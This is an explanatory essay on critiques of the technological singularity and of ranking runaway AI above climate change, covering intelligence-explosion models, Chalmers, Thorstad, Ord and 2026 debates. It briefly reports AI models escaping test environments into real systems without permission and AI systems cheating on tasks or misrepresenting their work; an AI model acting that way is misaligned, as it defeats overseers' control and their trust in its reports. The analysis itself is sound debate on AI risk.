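# Critiques of the technological singularity and of the claim that runaway AI is a more pressing threat than climate change

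## What do the singularity story and the comparison with climate change claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually driven by self-improving artificial intelligence (AI), becomes too fast for people to predict or control. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about a coming "singularity" in history after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. I. J. Good, another mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". He said it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer,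 wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would end the human era, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that human-level AI would arrive by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

For decades the singularity was a subject for futurists and novelists, but the heads of AI companies now speak of it as something already happening. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", though he also said that he saw one long exponential curve and no single tipping point. This is a much milder idea than Good's or Vinge's, so it helps to check which version a speaker means.

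### The terms

The proposed mechanism of the singularity is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Whether this loop would run away or stall depends on whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder to get. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. In the usual account, AGI comes first, takes over AI research, and produces superintelligence.

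People disagree about what would count as AGI, so two people who disagree about when it will arrive may be forecasting different things. In a 2026 essay in Prospect, a British magazine, the essayist writes that proponents tend to say no when asked whether AGI would include empathy or emotional intelligence. Altman has set the bar at any task for which a machine can replace a "median" human. The essayist argues that this leaves a selection of abilities that happen to be technically achievable and commercially useful, and that it makes no scientific sense to describe them as general human intelligence. That may be too harsh, since a machine that could do most paid mental work would matter a great deal whatever it was called.

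Runaway AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people can no longer stop or correct. Alignment research tries to prevent this by making an AI system's goals match what people want from it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could recover. This distinction is central to much of the disagreement over climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype and has since put much of his money into AI safety, explained why in remarks published on Vikas Shah's interview site. Drawing on the astronomer Martin Rees, he argued that killing all of humanity is far worse than killing 90 per cent of it, because it also removes every future generation. Someone who reasons this way can regard climate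 change as horrific and still place it a whole category below AI. This reasoning comes easily to longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what people do now.

### Three claims that often travel together

People who say that runaway AI is a more pressing threat than climate change usually believe three things: that AI will soon improve itself explosively, that this could end humanity, and that this danger matters more now than climate change does. Their critics often refute one of these beliefs and assume they have refuted all three.

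A person can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Kurzweil expects a singularity and looks forward to it, and Altman titled a 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". Someone can also fear extinction without believing in an intelligence explosion, because an AI system could help a person design a lethal virus without first redesigning itself.

Even if AI has some chance of killing everyone, it doesn't follow that AI is a more pressing threat than climate change. That ranking also depends on how soon the harm would come, what anyone can do about it, and how much effort each problem already gets. A climate scientist could accept that AI poses a real risk and answer that warming is already under way and has a known cause, whereas the probability given for AI is a guess. Someone else could think climate change is the greater danger and still want the next pound spent on AI risk, because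 so few people work on it.

An AI agent breaking out of a test environment is evidence about whether AI can be controlled. It is only weak evidence about whether AI research will accelerate without limit, and it has no bearing on the climate.

### How climate change came into it

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems. He left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. That May he told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, in an interview the South China Morning Post ran as *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’*. He also said, "I wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which he called a huge risk, and he did not want to tell anyone to stop worrying about it. His reason for the comparison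 was that it is easy to recommend what to do about climate change, because if people stop burning carbon, things will eventually be all right. With AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do".

Hinton's remark is hedged, and it is about urgency. He did not say that AI would do more damage than climate change, or that it was more likely to. Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*, made the claim stronger, both in that headline and by telling readers that even climate change did not compare with AI. Most people have probably met the claim in that form. Hinton's argument also has an obvious weakness, because he spoke only of how easy it is to recommend action on climate change, and anyone who has followed climate politics knows that taking the action is much harder.

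Daniel also reported, however, that Hinton called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic", arguing that China would carry on if the United States stopped. Hinton wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into making it safe.

Tallinn had made a stronger comparison two years earlier, and had given more reasons for it. In *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded to reduce extreme risks, the host asked him to rank the threats to humanity. Tallinn put AI first, synthetic biology second and "unknown unknowns" third. He did not list climate change or nuclear war. He was using a test common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good. The test considers how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. He said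 AI risk still came out far above any other on that test.

He thought it more plausible that AI or an engineered organism would kill everyone than that nuclear weapons or climate change would, and he deferred to the philosopher Toby Ord for the numbers. He considered climate change "very plausibly an existential risk", but probably not within the next fifty years, whereas he thought AI was one within the next ten or fifty. The deciding argument for him seems to have been that if people get AI right, it can help them fix the other problems, but fixing the other problems would still leave the risk from AI. This is the most interesting of his arguments and the one that depends most on the singularity story, because it assumes an AI powerful enough to make the remaining risks manageable.

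Three weeks later a simpler version was circulating. In an interview with the American broadcaster CNBC, which Protothema's *These are the 3 existential threats for humanity* (2021) retold, Tallinn said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario, in which warming feeds on itself. By 2023 an opinion article for the Turkish broadcaster TRT World gave his view in one sentence, that rogue AI is a greater danger than the climate crisis, without his reasons. Both men's comparisons lost their qualifications as others repeated them. Critics of the simplified version are responding to a view that people do hold, but it is not quite what Hinton or Tallinn argued.

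The third landmark is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023 for experts and public figures to sign. It calls for work against extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but makes no comparison with climate change. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that they hoped to open up the discussion.

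The statement's wording gives little reason to read the omission of climate change as a snub. "Such as" introduces examples, and "alongside" puts AI next to the other risks, not above them. The signatories also included Bill McKibben and Andrew Revkin, two of the best-known American writers on climate change, who are unlikely to have thought that they were demoting it. The omission does show that the organisers wanted AI grouped with pandemics and nuclear war, which are sudden and which governments already treat as emergencies.

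### September 2026

The dispute had never quite gone away, but it returned with unusual force on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. Coxon wrote on the social network X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

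Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes at length a passage in which Coxon wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." He did not mention climate, but burning fossil fuels is a human activity, so his statement, taken literally, ranks AI as the greater danger. On that reading, it goes further than anything Hinton said in 2023, and Coxon did not qualify it with "might."

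Coxon's complaint about the AI companies was narrower than the headlines implied. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that he called their safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, but did not call it a sham. In his view, researchers see the hazard and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He feared what the race would do later, though Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reported him saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals.

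Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...". Accounts of his seniority differ. Stanciuc called him a serving executive, while the essayist in Prospect described him and Coxon as foot soldiers. Either way, his reply is good evidence of what a well-placed person in the industry sincerely thinks, and of the state of the work he runs. The percentage is his personal estimate, and he posted no calculation with it.

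Both men said that the AI models of 2026 pose no threat of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Coxon told CNN that the worst these models could do was hack into something and perhaps do a lot of damage to infrastructure. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, so his judgement of the danger depends on the forecast of an intelligence explosion. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems without permission, and Coxon called such incidents "warning shots".

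The next day, on the BBC programme *Newsnight*, the presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. He said ten per cent was "not an unreasonable estimate", and when she asked again he answered "Yes." The clip spread widely. Coverage gave less attention to his next remark, reported in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. He thought only that a figure as low as 1 per cent would be very foolish. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026) that Hinton used to think the danger was thirty to fifty years away, later ten to twenty, and now perhaps ten or fewer.

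By October, Hinton had changed the number again, or at least how he framed it. He told *The Guardian* that the chance of extinction was 10 to 20 per cent over the coming decades, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese column on the interview. He also said that he was not making a prediction. He gave a number to convey how serious the risk was, much as people would refuse to get into a car if told it had a 10 per cent chance of rolling over. The ranking of AI above climate change should presumably also be read as an expression of alarm more than a measurement.

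### Who is arguing with whom

Existential-risk researchers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that advanced AI could end humanity and that preventing this deserves priority. Critics concerned with present harms point to damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, exploited data labour, surveillance, fraud and pollution. They include Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who argues that rules written around "a future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies. This is the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Sceptics about the technology doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, or that an intelligence explosion is possible.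 Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chip-maker Intel, and the psychologist Steven Pinker both disputed the singularity. Climate advocates object that AI competes with their cause for attention and consumes a great deal of electricity.

Some people hold more than one of these positions. The linguist Emily Bender and other critics of AI's present harms are often sceptical about the technology as well, but they need not be, because an AI system can be both dangerously powerful and unjust today. The TRT World article dismissed superintelligence as a dominant theme and attacked the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month halt to training the largest models. The article nevertheless favoured the letter's underlying idea of stopping further training for the sake of governance.

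Tallinn's position is even harder to classify. He has argued for ranking AI above climate change, yet he co-founded a research centre in Cambridge that studies a wide range of risks, including climate change. According to *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, he calls the centre a "broad-spectrum antibiotic". He backed the 2023 letter, but he had also led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, which did not sign it. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) quoted him as unsure whether anyone should be doing what Anthropic does. He said he invested to displace money from people who did not care about safety, and he had concluded that the plan had failed.

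Warnings that AI could cause human extinction come from both inside and outside the AI industry, though critics often attribute them to the industry. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement, but so did more than a hundred professors of AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists philosophers, legal scholars, economists and pandemic scientists among the signatories. Hinton left his job at Google before he began his warnings. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. People in the industry also disagree about the risk. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI boom, said in September 2026 that he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, and that the extinction figure was not based on science or research,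 as DoNews recounts.

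## Is a runaway intelligence explosion likely?

Coxon's alarm depends on a forecast that AI will take over the work of improving AI. For most of the sixty years since I. J. Good made that forecast, people argued about it with almost no evidence, because no machine could do any of that work. Some machines can now do some of it, so there is at least a little quantitative evidence.

### Chalmers's argument

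The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's reasoning into steps, so that anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to say which step fails. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

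Each step in Chalmers's argument has the condition "absent defeaters". Defeaters are anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers also allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each step after it. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Even if his argument succeeds, it does not support Coxon's date of the end of the decade.

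Chalmers had two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain seems to be a machine, and people can in principle emulate a machine. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, ought to be able to do so faster. He argued that getting from there to AI smarter than any person requires an extendible method, meaning one that its users can easily improve. Parents already produce human-level intelligence, but not by an extendible method. Machine learning is extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's language models came out of machine learning, so this step is easier to accept now than it was in 2010.

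Most of the dispute is about the last step. If people build an AI slightly better than themselves at designing AI, it can design a successor slightly better than anything they could have designed, the successor can do the same, and enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. This works only if every gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He recognised that it could fail if, for example, a 10 per cent gain led to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Gains that keep halving like this never add up to more than about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

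Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. But he argued that a relatively small gap in design ability, that between Alan Turing and an average person, made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". He thought the process was more likely to stop because people, or the machines themselves, decided not to continue.

### Thorstad's objections

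Another philosopher, David Thorstad, thinks the Turing example is far too weak to support the argument (*Against the singularity hypothesis*, 2024). Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so his success doesn't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design a computer, since some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and could not have designed one.

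Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is real and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to the assumption that growth will then keep accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. In Nick Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary and says they need extraordinary evidence. He cites a well-known model from 1960 that fitted the growth of world population very well but gave an infinite population by 2026.

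Thorstad's best evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the slow fish near the surface are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding people and money, while its research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that handing the research to an AI does not help, because the remaining ideas are harder to find whoever looks for them.

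Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Physical limits are even harder to get around. The best transistors are only about ten atoms across, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad argues that extra computing power yields disappointing gains. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. If intelligence did keep pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and anyone who believes that needs to explain what the number means.

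This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On the Elo scale for chess, each fixed gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had already noticed the same difficulty with his own argument. If it works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a logarithmic version of that measure.

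The fishing argument is much better, but the drug and chip figures come from fields where adding a researcher meant raising, training and paying a person. In an intelligence explosion, each discovery makes the next one harder to find but also increases the number of researchers looking for it. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

### What turns on the rate of return

Economists and AI forecasters often write the feedback loop as a single equation:

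dA/dt = cA^k

Here A is the level of AI technology, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. The constant c sets the initial pace. The exponent k, the rate of return, measures how much a better AI speeds up its own improvement. If A starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year, A depends on k as follows.

| Time elapsed | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
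| 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.4 | diverges |

When k is 0.5, doubling A makes progress only about 41 per cent faster, so each doubling takes longer than the last. When k is 1, A grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. When k is 1.5, doubling A makes progress almost three times as fast. Each doubling then takes about 71 per cent as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years, which mathematicians call a singularity.

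The columns hardly differ in the first year. Someone who measured AI progress that year, with the usual measurement errors, could not tell which future was coming. This partly explains why well-informed people can look at the same few years of data and disagree so completely.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, the philosopher whose numbers Tallinn relied on, derives k from a standard model of economic growth. The model includes two things that slow research. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output, an effect captured by λ. Ideas also get harder to find, as in Thorstad's pond, and β reflects how quickly this happens. If AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed, the amount of research labour rises in proportion to A, and k equals 1 + λ − β. Growth then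 accelerates if λ is greater than β.

So the equation already includes diminishing returns, and an explosion can still happen. Thorstad knows that some of his opponents include them. Ruling out an explosion on these grounds requires showing that β is the larger number, and the history of drug research can't show that about AI.

### What A leaves out

Ord calls it "remarkably unclear" what A should measure. Recent modellers have mostly chosen efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given stock of computers can do. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. The best-known models of an intelligence explosion take this approach, and Ord points out that they describe a labour explosion, since nothing in them becomes more intelligent. He regards this as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also spend their time making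 AI more intelligent.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and it has a large effect. If k stays at 1.5, as in the column of the table that diverges, but improvements arrive once a year instead of continuously, A is about 8.8 after four years. Ord proves that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero.

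This rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, though Ord is not sure anyone in the field believed in one. Even Kurzweil found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. But it does not rule out an explosion, because growth can still be faster than any exponential with a fixed generation time. Someone living through it would not much care that the curve never became vertical.

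Growth also has to stop somewhere, and Forethought, a research organisation that takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, agrees. Its *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* describes accelerating growth as always one part of an S-curve, which steepens, slows and goes flat. Critics who object that nothing grows for ever are therefore making a point that Forethought already accepts. They would have a much stronger case if they could show that AI will level off near its present abilities. A plateau at three times today's level would be an ordinary technological success, whereas one at a thousand times might be close to what Good had in mind. Nobody has a good way of estimating where the plateau lies.

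### Pinker and Alexander on whether intelligence is one quantity

In autumn 2026 Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander disagreed over whether intelligence can be plotted on a curve at all. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate, and Pinker replied with an open letter that made four arguments. The first was that people who fear superintelligence mistakenly treat intelligence as a single quantity, which they extrapolate from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn only so much about the world without observation and experiment.

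Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs nothing more philosophical than that. People, rats and other animals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and AI models show a similar pattern. He cited a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on any benchmark. He also argued that the vagueness of a word proves little, citing a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "demonstrated" that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

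Alexander also reviewed Pinker's record. By his account, Pinker has doubted since 2019 that each generation of AI would improve much on the last. In 2022, as part of a wider argument, Pinker noted that the models of the day could not work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another, a problem GPT-4 could solve. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just short of the human level. The record counts against Pinker's confidence, and anyone who now says that AI is about to stall should explain why this time is different.

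Alexander's cruise ship example shows only that we can rank things without an exact definition, whereas a forecast of explosive growth needs a quantity that can double. The 80 per cent figure is also limited. It covers a period when developers improved their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, so it is hardly surprising that most abilities improved together. If AI systems begin to redesign themselves to be better at AI research, their other abilities may not improve as well.

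Chalmers anticipated most of this in 2010 and offered a version of his argument that doesn't rely on intelligence. It requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. An explosion could then occur even if Pinker is entirely right about intelligence. The disagreement would be about how closely programming is linked to other abilities, and the evidence Alexander cites suggests that the link has been fairly strong so far.

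Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers connected with Google, reject the idea of intelligence as a single quantity but not the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, they call the picture of one titanic mind pulling itself up to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They expect AI to develop as a society of many systems, deeply entangled with people. A society can also grow quickly, so their view changes what an explosion would look like more than how likely it is.

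The other half of Pinker's objection, that knowledge requires experiment, is harder to answer. However intelligent a machine is, it cannot know how a new drug behaves in a human body if nobody has tried it. It is less clear how much the need for experiments would slow AI research itself, because those experiments run on computers.

### The 2026 case for an explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case. Its twenty-two authors include Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. This is far more modest than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks, since it involves no infinity and doesn't require AI to exceed human intelligence as far as humans exceed mice. The paper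 concentrates on software because a company can use better software for research almost at once, whereas better chips depend on factories and take longer.

Their argument begins with the size of a potential AI workforce. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, a token being the fragment of text that a language model reads or writes. An AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That implies a workforce of about 20 million, though they allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert exists and would cost no more to run than today's models.

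Chan and colleagues then list possible obstacles, much the same as Thorstad's: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time regardless of who runs them. They have numerical estimates only for diminishing returns. An analysis by Ho and Whitfill of three areas of AI research put the ratio of λ to β between 1.2 and 1.9, and anything above 1 means acceleration. Averaging across the three areas gives a k of about 1.39. If AI software now doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

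The 17 months would start only when AI does all of the research, which it does not yet do, and the estimate assumes that nothing else slows progress. The ratio is also very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the range that Ho and Whitfill consider 90 per cent likely extends below 1, in one case to 0.38, and at such values progress would fade. The data come from years in which companies were also buying vastly more computing power, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from that. The true ratio would then be lower. Other omissions would make the true ratio higher than estimated. For instance, most estimates ignore the improvements developers make after a model's main training. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all of these limitations, some of them in notes.

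They acknowledge that little is known about the other obstacles. AIs doing research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. The limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion can't happen if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments are a good guide to large systems. Training runs can take three months or more, which is the kind of delay Ord's generation time describes. Developers can sometimes avoid a new run by improving an existing model, but nobody knows how much progress they can make that way.

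The nine-tenths rule illustrates how tasks that resist automation would limit the speed-up. If one-tenth of the work could not be automated, AI could make the whole at most ten times faster, which would rule out Bostrom's model but still allow everything Chan and colleagues describe. If half the work could not be automated, AI could at most double the pace. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on which tasks will resist automation.

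Their forecast is more cautious than their critics suggest. Under "some tentative extrapolations" of recent trends, they write, AI will automate research projects of several months by mid-2028. The extrapolation uses figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length has doubled about every three months since 2024. They say that full automation within the next few years "should be taken seriously". They are more confident about partial automation, and say that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years. They leave open whether an explosion would follow.

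Others are less careful. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled a November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

### Does anyone know the route to AGI?

That November, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) replied to Chan and colleagues in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, which argues that the AI race endangers the climate and that the expectation of imminent AGI is baseless. They argue that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI because nobody knows how to achieve it, and anyone who did know would have done it already. In their view, AI companies are therefore counting on AI to find the way by itself. But the researchers ask why, if people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, the machines they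 build should know. They conclude that any rational estimate of p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, should be tiny.

They report that Chan and colleagues predict the full automation of AI research by 2028. As the wording above shows, this is wrong. The date comes from a tentative extrapolation about projects lasting months, and Chan and colleagues describe full automation as a possibility that people should take seriously. The mistake matters because a firm prediction is much easier to call baseless than a warning about a possibility.

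The roadmap argument also has problems. People often build things before they understand them, and machine learning is largely a way of doing so. Engineers choose a goal, some data and a training method, and the resulting abilities have repeatedly surprised them. Chalmers's point about evolution also applies here, since evolution produced human intelligence without a roadmap. Someone could also know how to build AGI without having built it yet, because assembling the computers could take years.

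AI researchers might succeed where people have failed because there would be millions of them and they would work faster. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a million mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one very good one.

Hattiangadi and colleagues are more convincing when they say that progress could stall for reasons nobody has anticipated. It may require a discovery in cognitive science that no one has made, in which case writing code would not be enough. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year. But it supports only their claim that imminent AGI is "highly uncertain", not their further claim that the chance is "vanishingly slim". If nobody knows what AGI requires, nobody knows how long it will take, and it might arrive soon.

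By focusing on AGI, these critics also don't fully address Chan and colleagues' argument. That argument requires AI that can do AI research, and such a system might be very bad at plumbing or diplomacy. A critic who thinks the feedback loop won't start has to argue that AI research itself will resist automation, so it matters how much of that research AI already does.

### How much AI research does AI do?

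According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the code that the company approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that its AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI says that staff use AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google says something similar about its technical work. All of these claims are self-reported by companies that sell AI.

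Even if the figures are accurate, they measure who does the work, not how fast it goes. If AI did Anthropic's 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only about 35 per cent faster. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74 per cent, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. The amount of code AI writes is an even poorer guide to speed, because a researcher who spends half her week programming can at most double her output by handing all her programming to a machine.

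The trend deserves more attention than the level. A share that rises from 1 to 26 per cent in five months could quickly reach the range where speed-ups become large, since doing 90 per cent of the work in no time would allow a tenfold speed-up. But companies presumably automate the easy parts first, and the remaining work may be the hard problems that Thorstad would expect to be left once the easier ones are solved.

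Evidence on how well AI does this work is more mixed, and some of it also comes from the companies. The best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. One automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that success on a benchmark may not translate into productivity.

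In a July 2026 economic analysis, Tom Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to determine whether this feedback loop is under way. They asked whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if companies stopped adding people and computers. Chan and colleagues, who rely on the analysis, say the gains from automation have not yet reached that point, but newer systems are probably getting close. Companies have not published enough about how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research to allow a more exact answer.

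On this evidence, there is a real possibility that AI research will speed up several times over for a period within a few years. It would be rash to dismiss this as baseless or to call it the most likely outcome, because it depends heavily on a poorly measured ratio and on bottlenecks that nobody has measured. The evidence is much weaker for the older idea that machines will surpass people by as much as people surpass mice, because growth would have to continue despite all of these obstacles for far longer.

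### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think most of this debate has the wrong focus. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products on it, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around those products. The last stage is slow, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. A sudden leap in what AI can do in a laboratory would therefore not change the world equally suddenly.

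This scepticism is more useful than the claim that AGI is impossible, because it doesn't depend on AI failing to improve. Chan and colleagues concede part of it, accepting that superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulators take time.

The limits on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest inside AI companies, where the feedback loop would run. A hospital may need years to adopt a new system, but an AI developer can use its latest model to work on the next one almost immediately, and it knows its own research better than any customer could. Slow adoption also does not always make AI safer. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps to design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine.

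## By what measure could AI be a more pressing threat than climate change?

Even if AI research becomes several times faster within a few years, whether runaway AI is a more pressing threat than climate change depends on what "pressing" means. According to most published estimates, AI is more likely to wipe out humanity, but climate change is killing far more people now. It is harder to say which threat will kill more people this century, which one leaves less time to act, or where extra money would do more good, because informed people disagree about the relevant numbers by a factor of ten or more.

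### The chance of ending humanity

People who rank AI above climate change often take their numbers from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated that unaligned AI has about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He gave climate change and nuclear war about 1 in 1,000 each, and engineered pandemics 1 in 30. His total for all causes was 1 in 6, so AI makes up more than half of it.

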